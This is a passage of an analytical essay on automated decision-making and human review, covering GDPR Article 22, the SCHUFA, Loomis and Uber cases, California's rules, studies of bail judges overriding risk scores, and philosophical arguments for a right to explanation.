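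The legal result therefore depends on when a human reviews the case. If someone with real discretion considers it before the decision takes effect, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If someone looks at it only after the affected person complains, the decision was still solely automated, and the deployer needs an exception to have made it that way. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, advises making sure that a human can step back in when people feel that the result is unfair. That advice is sound, but following it satisfies only the duty to provide safeguards.

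Britain now puts more weight on reviewing decisions after they are made. As Mills & Reeve explain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets deployers rely on their legitimate interests as a basis for automated decisions, which EU law does not. In return, deployers must tell people about the decisions and provide a way to contest them, including human review. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken without "meaningful human involvement".

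The weak point of Article 22 is the word "solely". Read literally, it would exempt every refusal that an employee clicks to confirm. The Working Party's guidelines address the employee who adds nothing to the decision, but they don't resolve the harder case in which one company computes the score and another makes the decision.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice considered that arrangement in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only its customers made decisions.

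The Court rejected this argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a probability, and it relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

The court ruled this way mainly to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to the applicant how it produced the score. The lender would owe her an explanation if its refusal was automated, but it couldn't give one because it had bought only the score and didn't know the formula. Treating the calculation of the score as a decision gives her a claim against SCHUFA, which has the information.

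Under the ruling, an automated decision may already have occurred at the credit agency, even if a bank employee sees the score and signs the refusal. Calling the score "advice" no longer settles whether it counts as a decision, because the test is how the bank uses it.

The ruling awkwardly makes the agency's duties depend on other companies' conduct. The same score might be a decision when it goes to a bank that follows it nearly every time, but only information when it goes to a bank that weighs it with other evidence. I don't think this is as unfair as it sounds, because an agency sells its scores to be relied on, and it can ask its customers how they use them or set terms in its contracts. A more serious difficulty is that the Court didn't say how much reliance counts as "strongly". Refusal in almost all cases was enough, but it is unclear from the judgment whether a low score that leads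 to refusal in 70% of cases would be.

The judgment also leaves open how to treat scores that a bank calculates itself. The argument from the gap is weaker there, since the bank has the formula. Still, it would be strange if a score became advice rather than a decision just because the bank ran the same software itself.

### Loomis: a secret score as one input

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included results from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's criminal record and an interview. It rated him a high risk on all three scales.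 The judge mentioned these ratings when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its formula secret, and that a score based on data about groups denied him an individual sentence. The court rejected both arguments, reasoning that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge had other information and was free to depart from the score.

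The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison an offender or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports that contain a COMPAS score must carry warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

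One concurring opinion in Loomis distinguished considering a score, which the ruling permits, from relying on it, which the ruling doesn't. That is close to the distinction in SCHUFA, but the evidence used to apply it was very different. The Court in SCHUFA looked at what lenders generally do with low scores, while the main evidence in Loomis was the judge's own account, including his later statement that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but a person who has seen a high-risk rating cannot easily tell what he would have thought without it, and nobody else can check.

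Of the four parts of meaningful involvement, the judge does well on authority and other information but poorly on understanding. Nobody in the courtroom knew how the program weighed its inputs, and another concurring justice wrote that the Supreme Court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. A judge who is warned that the formula is secret has reason to be careful, but still doesn't know how much to discount a high-risk rating.

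The two courts applied different law, since Loomis relied on the constitutional right to due process and the GDPR doesn't govern criminal sentencing even in Europe. But the comparison shows that anyone writing a rule about recommendations must choose between trusting a competent official who says the score was one factor among several and looking at the pattern of results across many cases.

### The Uber fine

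In both of those cases, a human was involved between the score and the outcome. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had suspended drivers without human involvement, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000.

Uber used software to track drivers' behavior and customer ratings. According to a statement by the Dutch regulator, quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026), the software automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose ratings were too low. Drivers had no income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated, and the deactivation became permanent if their ratings stayed low. Signs of fraud included unnecessary detours that inflated the fare and trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber \$966 million for automating driver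 suspensions*. The regulator's findings cover 2018 to 2022.

The case began in France, where 171 drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French regulator, CNIL. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. The effect was significant because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn money. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. In a statement quoted by PPC Land, its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", before they took effect.

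Uber disputes both the findings and the size of the fine, and its answers bear on different points:

- It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. That matters for how much harm they did, but even a driver who is locked out for a day loses that day's earnings.
- It says that it has never automated permanent deactivation. This flatly contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings, so the dispute is over facts.
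- It says that few drivers were affected, and that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is an argument about the fine's proportionality. The figure also leaves out the suspensions for suspected fraud.
- It points to human reviews and to ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. A review before the suspension could take a case outside Article 22, but a dispute process afterwards could not. As Paganini notes, the appeal will also have to establish whether these protections existed at the time.
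- It says that it dropped the practices years ago. The authority agrees that they have stopped, though that doesn't make them lawful when Uber used them.

The authority could have fined Uber up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion, and the actual fine was a little under half of that. Uber has appealed, according to a Mills & Reeve article dated 4 November 2026, which gives no outcome. The fine may be reduced or annulled, since PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

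IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), an article from a Dutch technology news site, expects the appeal to clarify the line between flagging a case for a person and rubber-stamping a recommendation. It might, but only if Uber first proves that people were involved. If the judges accept that there was no human intervention, they can uphold the finding without saying how much would have been enough. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, a law firm's summary, describes the finding as a lack of meaningful human involvement. Under that wording, the authority could win even if Uber shows that an employee was present.

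In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed those decisions, but the court concluded that the employees' role was hardly more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

While the authority was finishing the Uber case, the EU was debating changes to the rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the new Article 22 would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of granting an individual right. The proposal would also explicitly allow a deployer to fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

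That last point concerns the exception for contracts, which currently requires a deployer to show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract. A regulator can object that an employee could have made the decision, and the amendment would rule out that objection. PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the new text. I think that is partly right, because Uber could have argued more easily that it needed automatic suspensions to run its contracts with drivers. But the exception would still have required safeguards, and the complaint that Uber kept drivers poorly informed would still have applied.

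The Commission's proposal is not law, and the Council and the European Parliament both have to approve a final text. A 2026 draft from the Council, which represents member state governments, reportedly dropped the change to Article 22. In November 2026, Mills & Reeve still described the article as a right with three exceptions. Deployers in the EU therefore have to follow the existing rule.

### California's two tests

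California has twice specified what a human reviewer must do. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. Among other duties, they must notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

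Human involvement has three parts under these regulations. The reviewer must

1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The reviewer has to meet all three conditions, so the employee who only clicks fails the second even if she has a degree in statistics and the power to approve any loan. These conditions are much more definite than the word "solely". Time isn't one of them, although one could argue that nobody analyses a file in 72 seconds.

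California's test covers less than SCHUFA does. An earlier draft of the regulations also included technology that substantially facilitates human decisions, for example when a score is a key factor in them, but the agency removed this in 2025. Under the final text, a decision still counts as human if a trained employee reads the whole file and then gives the score nearly all the weight. Under SCHUFA, the same employee may be drawing strongly on the score, which would make the score an automated decision. California's test concerns the reviewer's work, while the European one concerns how far the outcome depends on the score, so the two can give different results when a careful reviewer defers to the score.

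SB 947, a California statute about automated systems at work, was signed on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its central requirement is that when an employer wants to act against a worker because of a system's output, a person must find other evidence to support that output. The privacy regulations leave the need for such evidence to the reviewer's judgement. A manager can understand a productivity score, look through the personnel file and have full authority to dismiss someone, and still have no reason for the dismissal besides the score. But corroboration doesn't show that the manager was free to disagree.

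### Can a system's own data corroborate its output?

Much depends on what counts as support. For example, a ride-hailing company's software flags a driver for padding fares with detours. A manager opens the GPS log, sees the detours, and confirms the suspension. She has looked at evidence, but only the evidence the software had already used.

There is a reasonable case for calling this a separate decision. The log records what happened, and the flag is an inference from it, so a person can accept the record and reject the inference. She might see that every detour went around the same closed bridge. Similarly, a second doctor can check the first doctor's conclusion by reading the same X-ray. For some kinds of conduct, the log may also be the only record, and requiring another would prevent employers from acting on misconduct that the log plainly shows.

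The objection is that any mistake in the data affects both the software's flag and the manager's review. Suppose the software flags 100 drivers and is wrong about 20 of them. For 12 of the 20, a faulty GPS signal produced a record of a detour that never happened. The other 8 took a longer route because of a closed road. The log shows a detour for all 100. A manager who only checks whether the log agrees with the flag will confirm all 100, and the file will list each case as corroborated by a human. If she also asks why the driver left the route and checks for road closures, she can clear the 8. She can't identify the 12 GPS errors from the log, so she needs evidence from outside the system, such as the passenger's or driver's account.

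The Wisconsin court's demand for independent reasons has the same problem. A judge may cite a defendant's long criminal record as a reason for the sentence apart from the COMPAS score, but COMPAS calculates the score partly from that record. The record is still a good reason for a sentence, but it can't also confirm that the score is right, just as the driver in the earlier example shouldn't count a closed road twice when the app has already accounted for it.

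I would treat a reviewer's check against the system's own data as a separate decision if she could reach a different conclusion from that data and seriously considers whether she should. Such a check is enough when the only doubt is about what the record means. But if a driver says the record itself is wrong, a manager who rereads the same log has not checked what the driver disputes.

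## Whether human reviewers catch a system's mistakes

Laws that require human involvement in automated decisions are based on the assumption that it helps. A reviewer who checks a system's outputs before they take effect makes them more accurate only if most of the outputs she overrides are wrong. Some of the best evidence on whether reviewers achieve this comes from American bail courts, where judges see a risk score but can ignore it.

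### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means giving a system's output so much weight that one ignores other evidence. For example, a bank employee might confirm a refusal because the applicant's score is low, even though she has the applicant's new payslip in front of her. Complacency means not looking at the evidence at all. After months of sensible scores, the employee might stop opening the files and never see the payslip. Both come from trusting a system that usually works. Complacency seems to be worse when people have several tasks at once, because they turn to the work that isn't automated.

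Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people refuse to follow a system that does better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, after experiments in which people who saw an algorithm and a person make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm faster. People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output, but their adjustments can introduce errors.

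One employee can make both mistakes. She might follow the score for a year, see one approved borrower default badly, and then spend a month refusing applicants with good scores. Her override rate over the whole period could still look reasonable.

### The control problem

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted the irony that engineers automate an industrial task because a computer does it better than people, then ask a person to watch the computer and step in when it fails. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019) apply her argument to software that helps people make decisions. They use "control problem" to mean the tendency of people overseeing a reliable system to become complacent, over-reliant or too hesitant to contradict it.

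Bainbridge's work suggests several reasons why people monitor automated systems badly. A person often can't follow a computation quickly enough to check it. Even a motivated person can't watch for rare faults for much more than half an hour. Skills fade without practice, so someone who has only monitored a task for years may do it badly when she has to take over. Zerilli and colleagues concentrate on attitude, arguing that people stop checking a system once they have seen it succeed nearly every time. Research on aviation, shipping and driving suggests that operators become worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. Experts seem as prone to this as novices, and practice doesn't cure it.

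Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a human monitor doesn't make it safe to use a good but fallible system for high-stakes decisions. Either the system should be clearly better than people at the task, so that little is lost when they defer to it, or the deployer should divide the task and give people a real part of it.

Zerilli and colleagues also allow for a system so plainly imperfect that nobody is tempted to trust it blindly. This is risky because more mistakes can get through even when the reviewer catches a larger share of them. Suppose software assesses 1,000 claims and makes 10 mistakes, and a complacent reviewer catches 1, so 9 get through. Cruder software makes 50 mistakes on the same claims and keeps the reviewer alert, so she catches 35, but 15 still get through. She would have to catch at least 42 to do better than the complacent reviewer with the better software. Zerilli and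 colleagues reserve this option mainly for tools that contribute something people lack, such as patterns from a very large set of records, and they urge great caution even then.

Their example of a well-divided task is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts around 96% of them. In the design it announced in 2018, software accepts simple claims and passes the rest to staff, but can't decline any. Staff no longer have to approve routine claims such as stitched cuts, and they still decide the claims that need thought. If the software wrongly accepts a claim, the scheme loses money, but no injured person goes without help because of its decision.

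That solution works because one of the two errors does little harm. Bail is harder, since a mistaken release can lead to a victim being hurt, and defendants who are mistakenly detained can lose their jobs.

The evidence for the control problem also comes largely from cockpits and control rooms, where an operator watches for a rare fault and otherwise does nothing. A judge or loan officer must decide every case, which might keep her more engaged. Bail judges often disagree with their software, so the question is whether they do so when the software is wrong.

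### Judges who override the recommendation

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions made between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm rated each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, rejecting about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

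A judge might override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues account for this by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 defendants out of 100, they compare how many of her 80 miss court or get arrested again before their case ends with how many would have done so if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores.

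Some of the algorithm's 80 will be people whom the judge detained, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers use the outcomes of similar defendants whom more lenient judges released to help estimate this. They can make this comparison because which judge a defendant gets is close to random once the time of the shift is taken into account, so strict and lenient judges see similar people.

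Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, but they seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants, which did not detectably reduce misconduct.

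The judges in the study usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically took less than five minutes. The study is therefore better evidence about quick reviews than about careful ones. The law in that city also gave judges one measurable aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. Few loan officers or benefits officials have such a narrow task. Findings also vary between fields. Some research on child welfare suggests that caseworkers improved accuracy when they overrode the system, and that their overrides may have reduced racial disparities.

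### Showing the score at random

A trial can test the effect of a score more directly by showing it to judges in some cases and withholding it in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the trial as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges.

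The researchers faced the same gap in the data. If a judge sets bail for someone, nobody sees what that person would have done without it. Random assignment still lets the researchers estimate how much the score changes the number of people given unnecessary bail. Let $T$ be the number of people in a group who would stay out of trouble if released without bail, and $R$ the number of them the judge releases. She then sets bail unnecessarily for $T - R$ people. Nobody knows $T$, but two large random groups of the same size should have about the same $T$. If $R$ is 600 without the score and 620 with it, about 20 fewer people are given unnecessary bail when the judge has the score, whatever $T$ is. The opposite mistake, releasing someone who then offends, shows up in the records.

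The judge's error rate was the same with the score as without it. Replacing the judge with the score's recommendations would have led to significantly more errors for missed court dates and violent crime, and to bail for more people who would have caused no trouble.

This seems to contradict the study of the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm outperformed most judges. The threshold for recommending bail may explain part of the difference. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the algorithm or the judges were better at ranking defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, which were harsher than the judge's own decisions. A formula can rank people well and still recommend bail for too many of them. The two places also used different algorithms, so the threshold probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

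Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a large language model in the judge's place, and it too did worse than the judge. The paper dates from October 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026. It also concerns replacing a judge rather than advising one. The Public Safety Assessment gives only ratings and the facts behind them, while a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer, which might more easily persuade a reviewer who resists a bare number.

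*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a newer and larger trial of the same score in four Utah counties. The judges made their decisions from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation, score withheld | 70% | 42% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation, score shown | 76% | 48% |
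| Usual direction of disagreement | Judge more lenient | Judge harsher |

In both places, showing the score raised agreement by about six percentage points. That is a real effect, but the judges did not simply follow the recommendations. When the score recommended release in Utah, judges who saw the recommendation still set cash bail in about 72% of cases, compared with about 80% without it. Automation bias can't be the main explanation for decisions in a court like that, though it may still explain some of them.

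It is harder to say whether the Utah judges were right to disagree. When the score favoured release but the judges didn't see it, about 10% of the people they released were rearrested within two years, compared with 14% of those they gave cash bail. The judges may have spotted some riskier defendants, but bail can also change what people do afterwards, for instance if it makes them lose a job. Imai and colleagues warn that such raw rates can't show whether a decision was correct.

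Imai and colleagues also question what should count as a mistake. A risk score predicts what someone will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. They distinguish four kinds of defendant: those who will stay out of trouble with or without bail, those who will reoffend either way, those whom bail would stop from committing a crime, and those whom it would provoke into committing one. Two defendants can have the same high score even though bail would prevent a crime by one and provoke a crime by the other. A judge who releases the second without bail has contradicted the recommendation but probably made the better decision, even if the score is perfectly accurate.

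### People and machines together

Outside the courts, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a modest but statistically significant loss.

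The comparison is demanding. Suppose a doctor gets 80 scans in 100 right, the software gets 90 right, and the doctor with the software gets 86 right. The software has helped the doctor, but the combination counts as a loss because the software alone did better. The finding therefore doesn't mean that people do better without AI.

On decisions, people and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone, while MIT Sloan (2024), in its announcement of the research, described more promise in creative tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. One likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can also tell when the advice is bad.

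This is awkward for rules that require a reviewer, since deployers often buy a system because it outperforms their staff. But the experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few can have involved the kind of language model people now use at work.

### When oversight excuses a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a scholar of public policy and technology, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies can do harm, because the false sense of security they create helps governments adopt flawed or controversial tools.

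Suppose an agency wants to use software to flag benefit fraud. Critics say that a fifth of the flags will be wrong, and the agency answers that an official will check each one. Because this sounds responsible, the software goes into use, although nobody has tested whether officials catch any of the wrong flags. If they don't, the agency can also blame the officials for the result.

Green would require the agency to justify its use of the algorithm beforehand, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that case to public review. The burden of proof belongs with the agency because the bail studies show that a judge's legal power to disagree with an algorithm is poor evidence that she will disagree in the right cases.

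But his argument doesn't support removing the reviewer without changing anything else. In Dane County, following the recommendations without a judge would have produced more errors. A public review before adoption can't anticipate every unusual case, so people will still need to examine some individual decisions. A deployer shouldn't count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has measured which of the system's mistakes she catches.

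### Ways to make review work

The usual proposal is to train reviewers. Zerilli and colleagues are pessimistic about this, because warning people about automation bias doesn't seem to weaken it. Angelova and colleagues suggest instead teaching judges which outside facts the best judges use, such as a defendant's finances. That seems more promising, but they didn't test it.

Reviewers may also do better with fewer cases. According to Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A deployer could send them only the cases where the system has low confidence. Suppose a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and 30 of them are among the 200 cases with the lowest confidence. If a reviewer sees only those 200, she has five times as long for each one. She can't catch the other 20 mistakes, though, so the deployer should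 also send her a random sample of the remaining 800 cases.

Another remedy is for the reviewer to record her own decision before she sees the score. This protects her judgement from the system's influence and gives the deployer a record of what she would have decided alone. Zerilli and colleagues object that this comes close to telling people not to use the algorithm. Their objection has some merit if the reviewer then ignores the score, but it is weaker if a second person reviews the case whenever her decision and the score disagree. A drawback of this remedy is that someone has to study every file.

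Pressure to perform has mixed results. In a laboratory study from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias when participants were accountable for their accuracy. But in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior. Public scrutiny can encourage caution more than accuracy, because a judge who releases someone dangerous may face bad press, while few voters hear about someone she detained unnecessarily.

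Deployers can also test reviewers by slipping files with known mistakes among the real ones, recording how many mistakes the reviewers catch, and withdrawing the planted files before anyone acts on them. Zerilli and colleagues think such "catch trials" could keep people alert, though they want more research. The trials also give a deployer the evidence Green asks for, at least for the kinds of mistake it plants.

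### What accuracy leaves out

One reason people want a human reviewer, apart from accuracy, is that she may know an unusual fact, for example that every driver flagged for taking a detour had come to the same closed bridge. The experiments capture this only indirectly. The best judges in the mid-Atlantic city appear to have used facts the algorithm did not, but the study measured the benefit only as reduced misconduct. An average can also hide a reviewer's value in strange cases. If she corrects 2 bizarre errors in 1,000 cases but makes 5 ordinary ones, she lowers accuracy, even though the 2 people she helped might have had no other protection.

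A judge might also accept a slightly higher risk out of mercy, for example by releasing a man whose daughter is dying. If he then misses a court date, the accuracy studies count the release as an error. None of these experiments measures mercy, and it was not a factor in bail decisions under the law in the mid-Atlantic city. The framework of Imai and colleagues could include some of it by counting unnecessary detention as a harm, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give that harm. Lenient overrides are also not necessarily merciful, since a judge may sympathize mostly with defendants who resemble her.

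A reviewer also gives people someone to blame. The trials and the meta-analysis don't measure this, but a natural experiment studied by the economist Alex Albright bears on it. Bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others, and lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a judge faces less blame if the defendant reoffends when there was a recommendation. That may be good for defendants whom fearful judges would otherwise detain, but it also means that the judge who signs the order carries less of the responsibility for it.

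## What explanation is owed to the person affected

Reviewers miss many of a system's mistakes, and the person affected may then be the only one left who could notice them. A refusal without reasons gives her little chance to do so. In 2015, an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak or walk, and she wanted him to move into her apartment so she could care for him. Her building's manager ordered a screening report on him, which flagged a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, charge or outcome. Mikhail had no criminal conviction. As Rubel, Castro and Pham recount in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, the manager turned him away without knowing what he was supposed to have done, and his mother couldn't dispute a charge that nobody had described to her.

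### Three answers to the same question

If the loan applicant with a score of 0.65 asks her bank for an explanation, the bank could tell her how its system works in general, by listing the facts that go into the score, roughly how they count, and the threshold. It could also explain her case, for example by telling her that her debts brought her score below 0.70. Or it could justify using the system at all, with evidence that the score predicts repayment and reasons why debts are fair to consider.

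The explanation a person needs depends on their purpose. Someone who plans to apply to a bank next year, or an adviser who helps many applicants, needs to know how the system works in general. Someone the bank has just refused needs an explanation of her own case. The justification for the system matters to everyone subject to it, but few of them could assess it alone. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) proposes that experts test whether a model is reliable, and that the public is entitled to assurance that they did so properly.

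One answer can't stand in for another. Suppose the bank shows that its score predicted repayment well for 100,000 borrowers. That helps to justify the system, but it doesn't tell the applicant that her file contains somebody else's debt. Equally, the bank could tell her truthfully that her postcode lowered her score and still have no good reason for using postcodes. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people who want to contest a decision need its rationale as well as transparency about the system. (They may need evidence too, as *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out.)

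### Vredenburgh's argument for a right

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the best-known case for a right to explanation in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so they need a justification, and hers has five steps.

1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules.
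2. This interest is especially weighty in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid.
3. Opaque rules and opaque algorithms threaten it.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
5. Institutions can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.

Self-advocacy in her sense covers having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of these, because nobody tells him the charge or the procedure. Her second step excludes most guidance because people can usually decline it, as when a driver switches off a navigation app. Few people can do without courts, and staying out of the credit system can leave someone without a home or an education.

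The fourth step is less obvious, since evidence of wrongdoing might seem to be enough. Vredenburgh's example is Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skill service jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on the friend's remark. Behm managed without an explanation, but most people in his position have no lawyer in the family and would not see why a low score on a personality test might be unlawful. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know why an employer thinks a test is relevant to the job. The example also supports the conclusion that most people need a lawyer rather than an explanation, and she partly accepts this by including free experts and advocates in the right to explanation.

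She asks institutions to explain less than the phrase "right to explanation" suggests. They must state the relevant rules at a high level, give the main reasons for them, and say what generally causes the outcomes that the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. They need not reconstruct how each decision came about. She supports this with an Australian program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a fruit picker earned \$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The program would assign the picker \$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no income and was entitled to help. Once campaigners published the method, people could correct such mistakes without learning how the program had handled their own file.

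That works because the error was in the rule. In Mikhail Arroyo's case the rule might have been clear (no tenants with certain convictions), and his mother would still have needed to know which record the company had attached to his name. Vredenburgh's argument seems to also support explanations of individual cases, at least where mistakes are likely to be in the person's file.

She also makes the duty depend on the stakes, so the right doesn't apply when they are low. When they are high, an institution that allocates harms or entitlements may not use a procedure so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply with it. A more abstract explanation may be enough for high-stakes benefits, such as a place in a competition. This order of priority is sensible, though Munch, Bjerring and Mainz note that writers who make the right depend on high stakes have generally left the details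 vague.

### Other grounds for the duty

An explanation can be owed even to someone who has no use for it. Suppose the applicant is about to emigrate and will never apply to this bank again. She has nothing to plan and no wish to complain, so an argument from self-advocacy gives her only a weak claim to an explanation. But she may still want to know whether she is a bad risk or the victim of a clerical error.

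Rubel and colleagues can account for this. They base the duty to explain on respect for autonomy, and they distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to govern one's own beliefs and attitudes by making sense of the world and one's place in it. Withholding an explanation can damage cognitive agency even when the person can no longer do anything about the decision. They discuss Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who lost a job at the Red Cross because a screening company had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. She later found the wrong information at at least ten other companies. Taylor was still better off than the Arroyos, because she knew what the accusation was.

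*Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (2021) argues that an institution may subject people to a system only under principles that each of them could reasonably endorse. It applies this test to IMPACT, a system that Washington, DC used to rate its teachers. The city fired roughly the bottom 2% in 2010 and the bottom 5% in 2011. Much of the rating was based on an estimate of each teacher's effect on test scores, although the American Statistical Association reports that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in scores. Even with a flawless explanation of her own rating, a fired teacher could have had good reason to reject the system, because she also needed a justification for its use, and that justification was weak.

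Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe the people they decide about proper consideration. This involves duties about what to believe and how to act, and using an opaque system sometimes violates them. On this view, a bank that can't tell why its model gives an applicant a low score may have wronged her before she asks for an explanation, and a well-written letter afterwards would not repair that wrong.

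There is also a democratic argument for explaining government decisions. According to a MINT Research summary in *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Seth Lazar holds that the public must be able to know how those who govern it use their power and to challenge that use, which opaque systems threaten to make impossible. Reuben Binns relies on public reason, the idea that citizens should be able to accept the principles behind the rules that bind them. Huang and Grote use his argument to say that institutions should set out the norms behind the models they deploy. On these arguments, the explanation is owed to citizens as a group, so a government could owe one even if nobody who was refused a benefit wanted to pursue the matter. These arguments apply less easily to a small private lender, where the arguments from self-advocacy and consideration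 matter more.

### Is there a reason to report?

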